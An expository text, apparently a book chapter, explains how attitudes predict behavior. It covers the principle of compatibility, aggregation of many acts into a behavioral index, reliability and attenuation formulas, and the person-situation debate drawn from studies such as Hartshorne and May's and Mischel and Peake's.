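If matching works because it makes people consider the same things when they answer and when they act, then matching the four elements is only a means to that end. Schulze and Wittmann describe Ajzen and Sexton's version of this idea, belief congruence, which holds that an attitude should predict behavior well if the same beliefs come to mind on both occasions. Naming the action, target, context and time makes this more likely but cannot ensure it. For example, a man may think of the singing when he rates attending church next Sunday at 10, but only of staying in bed when Sunday morning comes.

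Millar and Tesser also proposed that attitudes predict behavior poorly when people focus on their feelings while forming the attitude and on practical considerations while acting, or the reverse. In 1986 they tested this by having people try out puzzles while thinking either about how the puzzles made them feel or about why they liked or disliked them. Some people then played with the puzzles for fun, while others expected the puzzles to help them on a later test. Ratings made while thinking about feelings better predicted how much people played for fun, and ratings made while thinking about reasons better predicted how much they played to practice for the test. Because the puzzles were the same in every condition, a researcher who checked only the target and the action would have missed this difference.

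The theses also suggest that people evaluate an act in several ways at once. When Schulze and Wittmann treated all beliefs about an act's consequences as one dimension, they explained 40 percent of the variance in attitudes. When they allowed for separate kinds of belief, they explained 51 percent. In most of the theses, these kinds concerned money and material benefits, morality, and the person's own needs and self-esteem. If one of these considerations dominates when people answer a question and another when they act, the question may predict behavior poorly even if it matches the behavior on all four elements. The theses did not test this, because they did not measure behavior.

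The distinction between active and passive behavior, which Paulson and colleagues studied, is a similar refinement. Someone who dislikes a politician may happily stay away from a rally but have no wish to protest outside it. A researcher who asks for an opinion of the politician does not know which response the person has in mind. Asking about staying away or about protesting would remove most of that uncertainty. The active-passive distinction is therefore most useful when the question names an object but no action. The distinction between feelings and reasons adds more to the original principle, because it can matter even when the question specifies the action.

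## Adding up different behaviors toward the same object

The case for keeping the question general and recording many kinds of behavior is much older than the principle of compatibility. In 1931, Thurstone's *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* defined an attitude as a feeling for or against something. In his view, it indicates whether a person's actions toward that thing are likely to be favorable or unfavorable, but not what form they will take. For example, a man who dislikes Prohibition, the ban on alcohol then in force in the United States, will probably act against it somehow, but his dislike doesn't indicate whether he will vote for repeal, give money to a campaign or brew his own beer.

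Thurstone's remark about two men who feel the same and act differently follows from this definition, as does his example of a man who favors Prohibition but violates it. A researcher who recorded only the man's drinking would take him for an opponent of Prohibition, but also recording how he voted, what he signed and where he gave money would probably show that he supported it even though he drank.

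If a favorable attitude can lead to any act at all, a defender of this reasoning can excuse every failed prediction by supposing that the person did something else that nobody recorded. Thurstone did acknowledge that the concept of attitude would be seriously limited in its usefulness if what people say had no relation to what they do. To test his idea fairly, a researcher has to decide in advance which acts count, then see whether people with favorable attitudes perform more of them overall.

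Ajzen and Fishbein require measures of attitude and behavior to match in at least target and action. A total of different behaviors toward the same object meets this requirement because, like a general attitude question, it does not specify an action.

### Why a total can follow the attitude

Fay and Gus, who like their church equally, do different things for it because Fay works on Saturdays and Gus is short of money. Suppose that a researcher follows them and four other people in the parish for a year. In the made-up record below, 1 means that the person performed the act:

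| Person | Attitude | Gives money | Works on the roof | Attends most Sundays | Helps at the picnic | Sings in the choir | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gus | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hana | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ivan | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Joy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Karl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attitude correlates at .41 to .43 with each of the five acts and at .96 with their total. The single acts are misleading because people have other reasons for them. Joy attends just to keep her husband company, and Ivan works on the roof because he is a roofer. But Joy's marriage doesn't make her sing in the choir, and Ivan's trade doesn't make him give money. Such reasons each affect only one or two acts, so they tend to cancel out in the total, whereas liking the church makes all five acts more likely.

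Real data are messier, and a real study would need far more than six people. The example also assumes that the other reasons differ from act to act. If all five acts had cost money, Gus's total would have been low however much he liked the church.

### A hundred religious acts

Fishbein and Ajzen put the idea to a much larger test in 1974. They measured people's attitudes toward religion with several questionnaires, then asked them which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. The attitude scores were usually poor predictors of any single behavior. Ajzen and colleagues report that the scores correlated between .61 and .71 with the total for all 100 behaviors.

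Other accounts of the same study give a range of .70 to .90. The lower range of .61 to .71 is safer, because Fishbein and Ajzen ran the study and are two of the four people who report that range. At .61 to .71, attitudes account for 37 to 50 percent of the variance in the total, while at .90 they would account for 81 percent.

The correlation between attitude and the behavioral total varied by no more than .10 across the questionnaires Fishbein and Ajzen used. Earlier researchers had worked hard to improve attitude measurement with disguised questions and separate scales for beliefs and feelings, with little success. In this study, the choice of attitude scale mattered much less than whether behavior was measured by a single act or by the total.

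James Jaccard found the same pattern that year with a personality trait. He compared people's scores on two dominance scales with their reports of dominant acts. The scores correlated only about .20 on average with single acts, but .58 and .64 with the total. The problem Wicker had found with attitudes therefore applies to traits too. Any broad description of a person will seem to predict behavior poorly if it is tested against only one of the acts it covers.

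These results also answer the complaint that matched questions require a new question for every act. Thurstone had warned against multiplying explanations in this way. He wrote that biologists had made the idea of instinct useless by defining instincts by overt acts, which left them with as many instincts as acts. One attitude toward religion that predicts the combined total of 100 acts is a simpler explanation than 100 attitudes that each predict one act.

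### Is the total a second attitude scale?

The people in both studies reported their own behavior. A skeptic can therefore argue that Fishbein and Ajzen only found that people's answers to two questionnaires about religion agreed, and never compared attitudes with behavior.

The difference between an attitude questionnaire and a behavior questionnaire can be slight. Kothandapani's attitude scales for birth control included the statement "I would volunteer to speak about the merits of birth control". If it had read "I have spoken about the merits of birth control", it would have been a report of behavior. Reports of behavior also involve judgment. A man who hears a psalm at a funeral may or may not count that as reading scripture, and he is more likely to count it if he thinks of himself as religious. Across 100 such decisions, his view of himself could noticeably raise or lower his total.

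The weak correlations with single acts do not answer the skeptic, even though people who were merely describing themselves as religious might be expected to do so on every item. The same pattern would appear if the list of acts were an attitude scale. If someone cuts a long attitude questionnaire in half, one item from the first half will usually correlate only modestly with the score on the second half, because each item has its own quirks, while the total for the first half will correlate strongly with it. Adding up items usually strengthens correlations in this way, whether the items describe acts or opinions.

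This similarity would not have troubled Thurstone. He described a scale by a colleague named Rosander that asked people what they would most likely do in certain situations. In one, a Black visitor comes to a Sunday service at a church whose congregation has always been white. The ten possible responses run from welcoming him, or defending him against people who complain, to threatening to throw him out. Thurstone thought that scores on such a scale would probably correlate highly with scores on a scale of opinions. But Rosander's respondents only predicted their own behavior, and LaPiere's study of innkeepers showed how wrong such predictions can be. A high correlation between the two scales would therefore be weak evidence of how a congregation actually treats a visitor.

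To answer the skeptic, researchers have to record the acts themselves. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, did this with 44 residents of a medium-sized town. They measured each person's attitude toward the environment with a scale that earlier work had shown to be reliable. Over the next eight months, they gave everyone chances to help, such as by signing petitions, picking up litter and recycling, and recorded who did what.

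Attitudes correlated .29 on average with the single acts, accounting for about 8 percent of the variance. When Weigel and Newman combined acts of the same kind, such as those that involved petitions, the correlations generally rose somewhat. When they combined all the acts into one index, the correlation was .62, which accounts for 38 percent of the variance. That is within the range that Fishbein and Ajzen found for self-reported religious behavior, although Weigel and Newman used far fewer acts. Consistent self-description can't explain the result, because the index measured the residents' actual behavior.

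The sample was small, so the .62 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .40 to .77. The sample size also helps explain why the early literature looked so discouraging. With 44 people, a correlation of .29 falls just short of conventional statistical significance. If Weigel and Newman had offered the residents only one petition, they might well have found no significant relation between attitudes and behavior, as earlier studies had.

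Sivacek and Crano found a similar pattern with only three acts in their study of the graduation exam. Besides the signatures and the offers to volunteer, they recorded how many hours of help each student pledged. Across all students, attitudes correlated .34 to .43 with the separate acts and .60 with a scale made from all three. Part of the gain probably came from finer measurement. A signature divides students into only two groups, while the scale also separates those who only signed from those who signed and offered ten hours of work. The evidence is a little weaker than Weigel and Newman's because a pledge of hours is only a promise to help.

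Attitudes still predicted behavior better among students with more at stake when the acts were added up. Among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, attitudes correlated .53 with the combined scale, compared with .82 among the third whom it would affect most. Kraus's *q* for this difference is .57, at least as large as for the separate acts. If the weak relations among the less affected students had been due only to the peculiarities of each act, the gap should have narrowed once the acts were combined. Some of those students may not have cared enough about the exam to act, whatever they thought of it.

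Harrison, Newman and Roth took the same approach to jobs in 2006. They treated performance, helpfulness, lateness, absence and quitting as parts of one broad pattern of how much people contribute at work, and found that general job attitudes predicted it well. They combined correlations from many separate studies, so their conclusion depends more on statistical modeling than Weigel and Newman's does. But their study extends the argument to behavior that employers record for their own purposes.

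Studies with observed behavior rule out the simplest version of the skeptic's objection. A skeptic can still argue that attitude scores and behavior totals may be two signs of the same disposition, with neither causing the other. Thurstone more or less held this view. He compared an attitude to the volume of a glass paperweight, which one can find by measuring the glass or by seeing how much water it displaces. Neither method gives the "true" volume, and people trust both because the results agree. On this view, a correlation of .62 is a good reason to believe that environmental attitudes exist, but it doesn't show that changing someone's answers on the questionnaire would make them recycle. Weigel and Newman measured attitudes before the acts they recorded, so those acts could not have created the attitudes, though years of earlier recycling could have.

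### Choosing and scoring the acts

The quality of a behavioral index depends on the acts it is built from, so the researcher should start with a wide list. For religion, that means asking believers, unbelievers and people in between what someone who likes or dislikes religion might do. The list should cover acts that cost money, acts that take time, and acts people do with others or alone. It should also include unfavorable acts, such as talking a friend out of joining a church, because otherwise an indifferent person and an active opponent may both score zero.

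The researcher then has to decide which acts are favorable and which are unfavorable, so that unfavorable ones lower the total. This is often obvious. When it isn't, judges could sort descriptions of the acts, using a procedure that Thurstone used for statements of opinion. He had about 100 judges sort the statements into eleven piles, from one extreme of the attitude to the other, and gave each statement a value based on where the judges put it.

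Judges might sort statements according to their own views. Hinckley, a colleague of Thurstone's, tested this by having three groups sort 114 statements about Black Americans: white students who were friendly toward Black people, white students who considered them inferior, and educated Black judges. The three resulting scales were practically identical, so people who disagreed deeply about the subject could still agree on which statements were favorable to it. They might agree less about acts, since the same act can have opposite motives. For example, a person might read scripture every night out of devotion or to write a book against religion.

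An index of behavior should leave out acts that reveal nothing about the attitude, even if they involve its object. Himelstein and Moore's library petition, for example, would be a poor choice for an index of racial prejudice. Other cases are harder to spot. Thurstone gave out 1,500 questionnaires in which students chose between nationalities, two at a time. A fifth of the students chose the one they would rather associate with, and the others chose a fellow student, a neighbor, a husband for their sister or someone to do business with. All five questions put 20 nationalities in the same order. Yet Thurstone suspected that the order might have changed if he had asked whom the students would rather have as a servant, because that question has nothing to do with accepting someone as an equal. A person may gladly hire members of a group because he looks down on them, and an index that counted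 the hiring as friendly behavior would understate his prejudice.

Keeping only the acts that correlate with the attitude scale makes the test circular. Among 100 acts unrelated to the attitude, about five would correlate significantly with it by chance, and an index made from those five would appear to confirm the theory. The researcher should choose acts by their meaning before seeing the attitude scores, or choose them with one group of people and test the index on another.

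Even with a good list of acts, adding up how often a person performs each one can give a misleading total. A man who attends 50 services a year and does nothing else would score 50, while a woman who mends the roof, runs the picnic and teaches a Bible class would score 3. Scoring each act as performed or not performed avoids this problem, as Fishbein and Ajzen did with their list of 100. A researcher who wants to keep the information about frequency can instead convert each count to the number of standard deviations from the average for that act, so that no single act dominates.

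People also need a chance to perform the acts being counted. Someone who owns no property cannot refuse to rent to a member of a minority, so a list made up mostly of things landlords do would give that person a misleadingly low score for discrimination. One advantage of Weigel and Newman's method is that they brought the opportunities to each resident. Researchers who rely on acts from everyday life may need to score the proportion each person performed of the acts open to them.

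### Why reliability is not enough

Adding up single acts reduces noise, which is the common explanation of aggregation, but it does not remove an influence that affects every act. Suppose the researcher in Fay and Gus's parish recorded five kinds of giving: to the roof fund, the organ fund, the choir, the Christmas appeal and the weekly collection. Fay might give to all five and Gus to none, and a second year of records might show the same thing. The index would be highly reliable, but it would make Gus look as if he cares nothing for his church. His lack of money affects all five acts, so its effect accumulates in the total instead of canceling out.

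Ajzen and colleagues illustrate this point with discrimination against mentally ill people. Even an error-free measure of one discriminatory act would not capture what discrimination means, because people can discriminate in many other ways. An index has to cover a variety of acts that reflect how favorable or unfavorable people are toward the group. Ajzen and colleagues overstate the benefit, however, when they write that combining a large number of relevant behaviors essentially eliminates the influence of other factors. A long list cancels out influences that differ from act to act, but it keeps those that affect most acts in the same way, such as income, free time, poor health or an energetic temperament. An energetic person may do more of almost everything on the list, even for a church she only mildly likes.

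Concern for appearances is another shared influence, and observing behavior doesn't remove it. Thurstone gave the example of a politician who is openly hospitable to a Black man and reveals his real attitude only to a close friend. A researcher who followed the politician to ten public events would record ten friendly acts, which would be consistent because he wants votes. Recording ten more public events would not help reveal his attitude, but a few records of his private behavior might.

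A representative set of behaviors can still be narrow, because it has to match the breadth of the attitude question. Sivacek and Crano's three acts were all forms of campaigning, which was a reasonable sample of what students could do about one proposed exam but would be a poor sample of behavior toward education. If a researcher asks about attitudes toward the Sierra Club but includes recycling and cycling to work in the index, the total no longer measures behavior toward the club.

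Even the acts on a well-chosen list may not go together. Thurstone thought psychologists could justifiably speak of an attitude only to the extent that its different signs agreed. He applied the same standard to intelligence, which is a useful idea insofar as people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. If people who pray are no more likely than others to give money or attend services, a researcher can still add up the three acts, but the total would be hard to call a measure of religious behavior. Psychologists who tested schoolchildren's honesty in the 1920s had to consider whether the acts they measured were similarly unrelated. Before relying on a total, a researcher should check how strongly the acts correlate with one another, which also determines how much adding more acts would improve the measure.

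## The arithmetic of adding behaviors together

Adding acts together can raise a correlation a great deal or hardly at all, and a few short formulas show how much to expect.

### True scores and error

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the example of asking students their ages and having each toss a coin before answering. Students who get heads add a year to their age and students who get tails subtract one, so every answer is wrong. If they do this ten times, though, each student's average will be close to the right age, because the added and subtracted years mostly cancel out.

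Psychologists write an observed score as *X* = *T* + *E*. The true score *T* is the average a person would get over endless repetitions, and the error *E* is the amount by which this observation differs from that average. A true score can still be misleading, as it would be for Thurstone's politician, who is friendly only in public.

If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

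reliability = σ²(*T*) / [σ²(*T*) + σ²(*E*)]

The coin adds an error variance of 1. If the students' real ages have a variance of 4, the reliability of one answer is 4/5, or .80. In a class where the variance of real ages is only 1, reliability falls to .50, though the coin adds the same error. Reliability therefore depends on how much people differ as well as on the measure.

Researchers cannot observe true scores, but they can measure the same people twice in equivalent ways. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability.

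### How error weakens a correlation

In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that random error makes two measures correlate less strongly than the things they measure. This is called attenuation, and its size depends on both reliabilities:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, imagine two researchers who study how perceptual speed relates to general mental ability, each with 3,000 people. One finds a correlation of .45 using scales with a reliability of .90, and the other finds .30 using short scales with a reliability of .60. Dividing each correlation by the reliability of the scales gives a true correlation of .50 in both cases, so the two findings agree.

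A single act is usually a much less reliable measure than a questionnaire. If an attitude scale has a reliability of .90 and a record of one act has a reliability of .20, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only .42, the square root of .90 × .20. An observed correlation of .30, near the top of the range in Wicker's review, would correspond to a true correlation of about .71.

But random error can't explain every failure. On the same assumptions, Corey's correlation of .02 between attitudes and cheating would rise only to .05. Attenuation shrinks correlations in proportion, so correcting for it adds little to a correlation near zero.

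Schmidt and Hunter want researchers to make this correction routinely, and they reject the complaint that corrected correlations are "not real data". They are right if the question is how strongly an attitude relates to a general tendency to act. But a church predicting who will come on Sunday should use the uncorrected figure, because chance events will affect attendance that day. The correction also widens confidence intervals. With the reliabilities above, an interval of .20 to .40 becomes one of .47 to .94.

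### What repetition does to reliability

Instead of correcting for error afterwards, a researcher can reduce it by adding observations. Suppose that each observation has a variance of 1, of which *r* comes from true scores and 1 − *r* from error. When the researcher adds up *k* observations, each person's true score counts *k* times, so its variance grows to *k*²*r*. The errors are independent and partly cancel out, so their variance grows only to *k*(1 − *r*). Dividing the true variance by the total and simplifying gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

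reliability of the sum = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If one observation has a reliability of .20, the sum of five has a reliability of .56, the sum of ten has .71 and the sum of a hundred has .96. The first few additions help most, because going from one observation to ten adds .51, while the next ninety add only .25.

Textbooks usually warn that the formula requires parallel observations, meaning that they all have the same true scores and the same amount of error. Real acts rarely meet this condition. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) shows that the formula still works approximately for long tests if the items are a random sample from a large pool, even when they measure several different things. In Ellis's simulations, the formula can overestimate the reliability of short tests with such mixed items.

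The formula can also overpredict reliability somewhat when items have unequal amounts of error. Ellis gives an example of three items with a true variance of 1 and error variances of 3, 6 and 9. Their average reliability is .164, from which the formula predicts .37 for a three-item test, but the average over all possible three-item tests is .34. A list of religious acts is often short and mixed, and researchers seldom draw it at random, so they should treat the formula's estimate as a rough guide.

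### The correlation between an attitude and a total

When a researcher adds up religious acts, two averages are enough to calculate how strongly the total will correlate with the attitude. These are *a*, the mean correlation between the attitude and each act, and *b*, the mean correlation between pairs of acts.

First, the researcher standardizes the attitude and all *k* acts to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of two measures is the average product of people's distances from the two means, and for standardized measures it equals their correlation. The covariance between the attitude and the total is therefore the sum of the attitude's correlations with the *k* acts, or *ka*.

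The variance of the total has two sources. The acts themselves contribute *k* variances of 1. Each act also varies along with each of the others, which adds *k*(*k* − 1) covariances that average *b*. The total variance is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*b*. Since the attitude has a variance of 1, dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives the correlation:

*r* = *ka* / √[*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*b*] = √*k* · *a* / √[1 + (*k* − 1)*b*]

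A function in free statistical software, psychmeta's *composite_r_scalar*, does the same calculation with the formula in a slightly different form.

The table below applies it to acts that each correlate .15 with the attitude, about the average in Wicker's review. The acts correlate .05 with one another in one case and .50 in the other. The reliabilities come from putting *b* into the Spearman-Brown formula.

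| Number of acts | Correlation with attitude, *b* = .05 | Reliability of total, *b* = .05 | Correlation with attitude, *b* = .50 | Reliability of total, *b* = .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | .05 | .15 | .50 |
| 2 | .21 | .10 | .17 | .67 |
| 10 | .39 | .34 | .20 | .91 |
| 100 | .61 | .84 | .21 | .99 |
| No limit | .67 | 1.00 | .21 | 1.00 |

Adding up a hundred acts raises a correlation of .15 to .61 if the acts are only loosely related, but only to .21 if they are closely related. Adding up just two loosely related acts is enough to reach .21.

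### Why similar acts add so little

With a hundred acts, the covariance between the attitude and the total is 100 × .15, or 15, in both cases, but the standard deviation of the totals is about 24 when *b* is .05 and about 71 when *b* is .50. When acts are closely related, some people perform nearly all of them and others nearly none, and most of that spread has nothing to do with the attitude.

The five kinds of giving in Fay and Gus's parish would behave this way because they all depend on money. Recording gifts to a sixth fund would mostly give the researcher another measure of who has money.

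As the number of acts grows, the correlation approaches a ceiling of *a*/√*b*. The square of this ceiling, *a*²/*b*, is the proportion of the acts' shared variance that is associated with the attitude. If *a* is .15, this proportion is 45 percent when *b* is .05 (.0225/.05) and 4.5 percent when *b* is .50. Adding acts averages out what is peculiar to each one, but it can't raise this proportion. The total therefore has little to do with the attitude, despite its very high reliability in the table's last column.

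The formula can also be used to estimate how strongly the acts correlated with one another. If Weigel and Newman had added up standardized acts, the correlation could have risen from .29 for single acts to .62 for their index only if the acts had an average intercorrelation of no more than about .22. For Jaccard's dominant acts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about .10 to .12. In both studies, adding acts together worked well because people who performed one act were only slightly more likely than others to perform another.

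However, an average correlation can hide very different patterns. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* compares sets of six items, each with an average correlation of .30 and a calculated reliability of .72. In one set, every pair of items correlates .30. In another, the items form two groups of three, with correlations of .75 within each group and 0 between them. If the items were religious acts, the total score for the second set would mix two unrelated tendencies, such as generosity with money and a love of singing.

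Adding more acts of the same two kinds would not solve this problem. The chapter also describes a hypothetical twelve-item test of neuroticism. All the items share something general, such as distress, and smaller groups of items also share something narrower, such as anger or anxiety. The total score has a reliability of .90, but only 54 percent of its variance comes from what all the items share. As more items of the same kinds were added, the reliability would approach 1, but that percentage would approach only 60.

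### Person, situation and occasion

"Error" has so far covered everything peculiar to one observation, but some peculiarities come back every time. Joy, who attends church to keep her husband company, is there most Sundays and does nothing else for the parish. Suppose that a researcher rates how much each parishioner does for the church in several situations, such as Sunday services, the picnic and the days of roof repair. The differences between people in any one rating have three parts:

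- The person part is how much someone does for the church in general, compared with other people.
- The person-by-situation part is how much more or less someone does in this situation than their general level would suggest. It includes Joy's regular Sundays.
- Occasion error is whatever affects only this observation, such as a cold or a flat tire.

Some situations also attract more effort from everyone, but that does not affect correlations.

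If the researcher averages over *s* situations, with *n* occasions in each, the share of variance that comes from the person part is:

σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(person-by-situation)/*s* + σ²(occasion)/(*sn*)]

With one observation per situation, this is the same as a formula that Ellis takes from generalizability theory, a method for separating sources of variance that Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed. The number of occasions, *n*, does not appear under the person-by-situation part, so watching the same situation again leaves that part untouched. Suppose that the three parts of a single observation are .20, .30 and .50:

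| What the researcher averages | Person | Person-by-situation | Occasion error | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | .20 | .30 | .50 | 20% |
| Ten observations of one situation | .20 | .30 | .05 | 36% |
| One observation in each of ten situations | .20 | .03 | .05 | 71% |
| Ten observations in each of ten situations | .20 | .03 | .005 | 85% |

The researcher learns far more about the person from observing ten situations once each than from observing ten Sundays, though both take ten observations. Even if the researcher recorded every Sunday for the rest of Joy's life, the person's share would not rise above 40 percent.

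An average over repeated Sundays can still look very reliable. With these numbers, averages from two separate sets of ten Sundays would correlate .91, because each person's Sunday habits recur in both. An average from ten Sundays would correlate only .36 with an average from ten days of roof repair. A researcher who reports .91 as the reliability of "religious behavior" has measured the reliability of Sunday behavior.

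Schmidt and Hunter describe the same problem in psychological tests. A man who has had an unusual experience with snakes may fear them less than his general fear of animals would suggest. Asking him about snakes again next month will produce the same misleading answer, while asking about dogs, spiders and bulls as well will dilute it. Schmidt and Hunter count such reactions as error because they are unrelated to the general trait. But whether the person-by-situation part is error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the aim is to predict whether Joy will attend next Sunday, her Sunday habit is what the researcher needs to measure.

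The formula also assumes that occasion errors are independent, which may not be true of observations made on the same day. Schmidt and Hunter distinguish momentary lapses, such as misreading a word, from transient errors, such as a bad mood that affects everything a person does that day. Asking more questions on the same day reduces the effect of lapses but not of the mood. Shifts in mood can be large. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* reports four mood measures with an average reliability of .84 at any one moment, but an average correlation of only .50 with the same measures 30 minutes later. If a researcher records ten helpful acts at one parish picnic, each person's total may therefore reflect how they felt that afternoon.

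### What the total cannot say about one act

Although the attitude correlates .61 with the total, it still correlates .15 with each act, so adding acts together does not improve the prediction of any single one. If half the parish holds a favorable attitude and half attends next Sunday, predictions of attendance from attitude will be wrong 42.5 percent of the time, however many other acts the researcher has recorded.

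Even a perfect measure of everything the hundred acts have in common would correlate only √*b* with a typical act, or .22 when *b* is .05. Adding the acts together helps so much in this case because each act depends mostly on influences it doesn't share with the rest, which also make single acts hard to predict.

For the same reason, the high correlation doesn't refute Wicker. The correlation with the total follows algebraically from *a*, *b* and *k*. Fishbein and Ajzen reported low correlations for single religious acts and a high one for all 100. The new information was that the acts were weakly enough correlated with each other, and strongly enough with the attitude, for their total to correlate highly with it.

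A word such as "generous" is useful in a similarly limited way. Buss and Craik (1983) draw on the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's view that calling people generous summarizes the trend of what they do, think and feel. A woman can be generous in this sense and still walk past a collection box this afternoon, and the description gives only a weak reason to expect her to stop.

### When adding acts makes a measure worse

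In 1983 the personality psychologist Seymour Epstein defended aggregation, arguing that single items of behavior are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure broad traits. He also warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and lower both reliability and validity (how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture).

The formulas show how this can happen. When *a* is .15 and *b* is .05, the total of ten acts correlates .39 with the attitude. If the researcher adds ten acts that correlate with neither the attitude nor any other act, the correlation falls to .30 and the reliability falls from .34 to .19. The extra acts increase the spread of the totals without adding any covariance.

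If the ten irrelevant acts correlate .50 with one another because they all depend on money, the correlation with the attitude falls further, to .18, while the reliability rises to .75. A researcher who judged the index by its reliability alone would think the new acts had improved it. Scoring mistakes can reduce the correlation to zero. This happens if five of ten equally good acts are unfavorable and the researcher forgets to reverse their scores, because they then cancel out the other five.

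Averaging over time can also hide a change. A man who attended every service through June and none afterwards has the same yearly total as one who went every other week, but only the second is likely to come next Sunday. This may have happened in Schwartz's study of volunteering, where students' two answers combined predicted their replies slightly less well than the later answer alone. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

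A total can lose information even when nobody's behavior changes. Fay and Gus have identical totals in the parish record, so a pastor who saw only the totals could not tell which of them gives money and which mends roofs. Whether a difference like this is worth keeping depends on whether it lasts. Researchers can find that out only by observing the same people repeatedly in more than one situation.

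## Repeating an observation and changing the situation

A teacher who catches a boy copying answers in a spelling test may wonder whether he will copy again next week. That depends on the temporal stability of his behavior, which she can learn about by watching more spelling tests. Whether he would also keep a lost purse or lie to his mother depends on cross-situational consistency, which she can't learn about from spelling tests, however many she watches. Psychologists argued for decades about whether people have traits such as honesty, partly because some of them used evidence of stability to answer doubts about consistency.

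### Eleven thousand schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested about 11,000 American schoolchildren with 33 tests of honesty, self-control and what they called service (helpfulness and generosity). In one honesty test, the researchers secretly recorded the answers the children had handed in. The next day the children marked their own papers using an answer key, and any changed answer was a sign of cheating. In another, children made marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and an impossibly good score meant that a child had peeked. Hartshorne and May also tested honesty at parties, in athletic contests and at home. In one service test, they gave each child a kit of school supplies and then a chance to give some of it to children who had none.

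Single tests of honesty correlated only about .20 with one another, so a child's score on one was a poor guide to their score on another. But copying from an answer key correlated nearly .80 with copying from a key on a parallel test about half a year later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait. They thought children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations, and that a child who cheats in class may be quite truthful at home.

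But when Hartshorne and May added up the service tests, the total correlated .61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley emphasized this figure in a 1983 article on what they called the principle of aggregation. They argued that researchers in many parts of psychology had found weak relations because they had relied on single measurements, and that Hartshorne and May had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own data.

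If the five service tests correlated .20 with one another, their total's correlation of .61 with reputation implies that single tests correlated about .37 with reputation on average. So a single test was probably more closely related to a child's reputation than to another test. This makes sense if teachers and classmates form their opinions by watching a child all year. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, give this explanation for the fairly high consistency that researchers find with ratings. In one study of delinquents, independent raters' scores for angry and defiant behavior correlated .52 across situations. By contrast, a 1936 study of punctuality, which used single observations in various settings, found little consistency. Raters may also see more consistency than there is, because a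 teacher who has decided that a girl is kind will probably notice her kind acts.

Other psychologists reanalyzed the correlations among the tests. In 1934 Julius Maller, who had worked on the service tests, found a common factor running through the measures of honesty, cooperation, self-control and persistence. In 1963 Roger Burton left out the less reliable honesty tests and analyzed the rest. The main component, the weighted total that captures the most variance, accounted for more than a third of it. Burton concluded that children carry some general honesty from one temptation to the next, but that the particular situation also plays a large role.

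Burton's result sounds more like a refutation than it is. If *k* tests all correlate *b* with one another, the main component accounts for this share of their variance:

share = [1 + (*k* − 1)*b*] / *k*

If six tests correlate .25 with one another, the main component accounts for 37.5 percent of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would still account for 17 percent, because each of the six components would have an equal share. A main component that accounts for a little over a third of the variance therefore reflects weak correlations between the tests. These correlations do count against Hartshorne and May's strongest claim, since unrelated habits would have produced correlations near zero.

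Researchers have followed up this work less than its fame would suggest. Bollich et al. (2015) observe that the literature on morality still emphasizes how much people vary, and that relatively few studies directly examine whether individual differences in moral behavior are stable. They set out to develop a reliable way to observe moral behavior outside the laboratory, where much research had relied on self-reports.

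### Epstein's daily records

In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed Hartshorne and May's work along with several other studies and found that behavior in one situation never correlated strongly with behavior in another. William Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, puts the highest of these correlations at about .30 to .40. Some psychologists concluded that traits do not exist and that psychologists should study situations instead. Wicker's review of attitudes led to a similar dispute a year later, and some of the replies were also similar.

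Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers had not observed people for long enough. He had students record their emotions and their best and worst experiences each day for about two weeks to a month. He also collected ratings by other people and more objective measures, such as telephone calls, lateness and heart rate. He then compared odd-numbered days with even-numbered days, first using one day of each kind and then averaging over more and more days.

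Measures from single days usually correlated below about .30. Averages over about two weeks often correlated .80 or more, and the pattern was similar for feelings, ratings and objective records. This is roughly what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, since averaging twelve days that correlate .25 with one another should give a reliability of .80. Epstein showed that low correlations between single days were compatible with large and lasting differences between people.

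But a student's odd days are much like her even days, so habits that belong to one situation recur in both averages, as with Joy's Sundays at church. If she makes many phone calls because her boyfriend lives in another city, her call record will be stable all month, yet she may hardly speak to the people on her corridor. Epstein's method could not distinguish her from someone who is sociable everywhere. Mischel had asked whether behavior stays consistent when the situation changes, and had never disputed that it can be stable over time.

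### Sixty-three students and nineteen measures

In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study that separated the two questions. They observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota, using 19 measures of conscientiousness. These included attending class, handing in assignments on time, taking thorough notes and keeping a tidy room. Because they had observed most of these behaviors more than once, they could calculate each correlation for single observations and again for averages:

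| What they correlated | Single observations | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| The same behavior at different times | .29 | .65 |
| Different behaviors | .08 | .13 |

Averaging more than doubled temporal stability, as Epstein would have expected, but cross-situational consistency barely rose. A student who came to class regularly in one part of the term usually did so in another, but was only slightly more likely than other students to have a tidy room.

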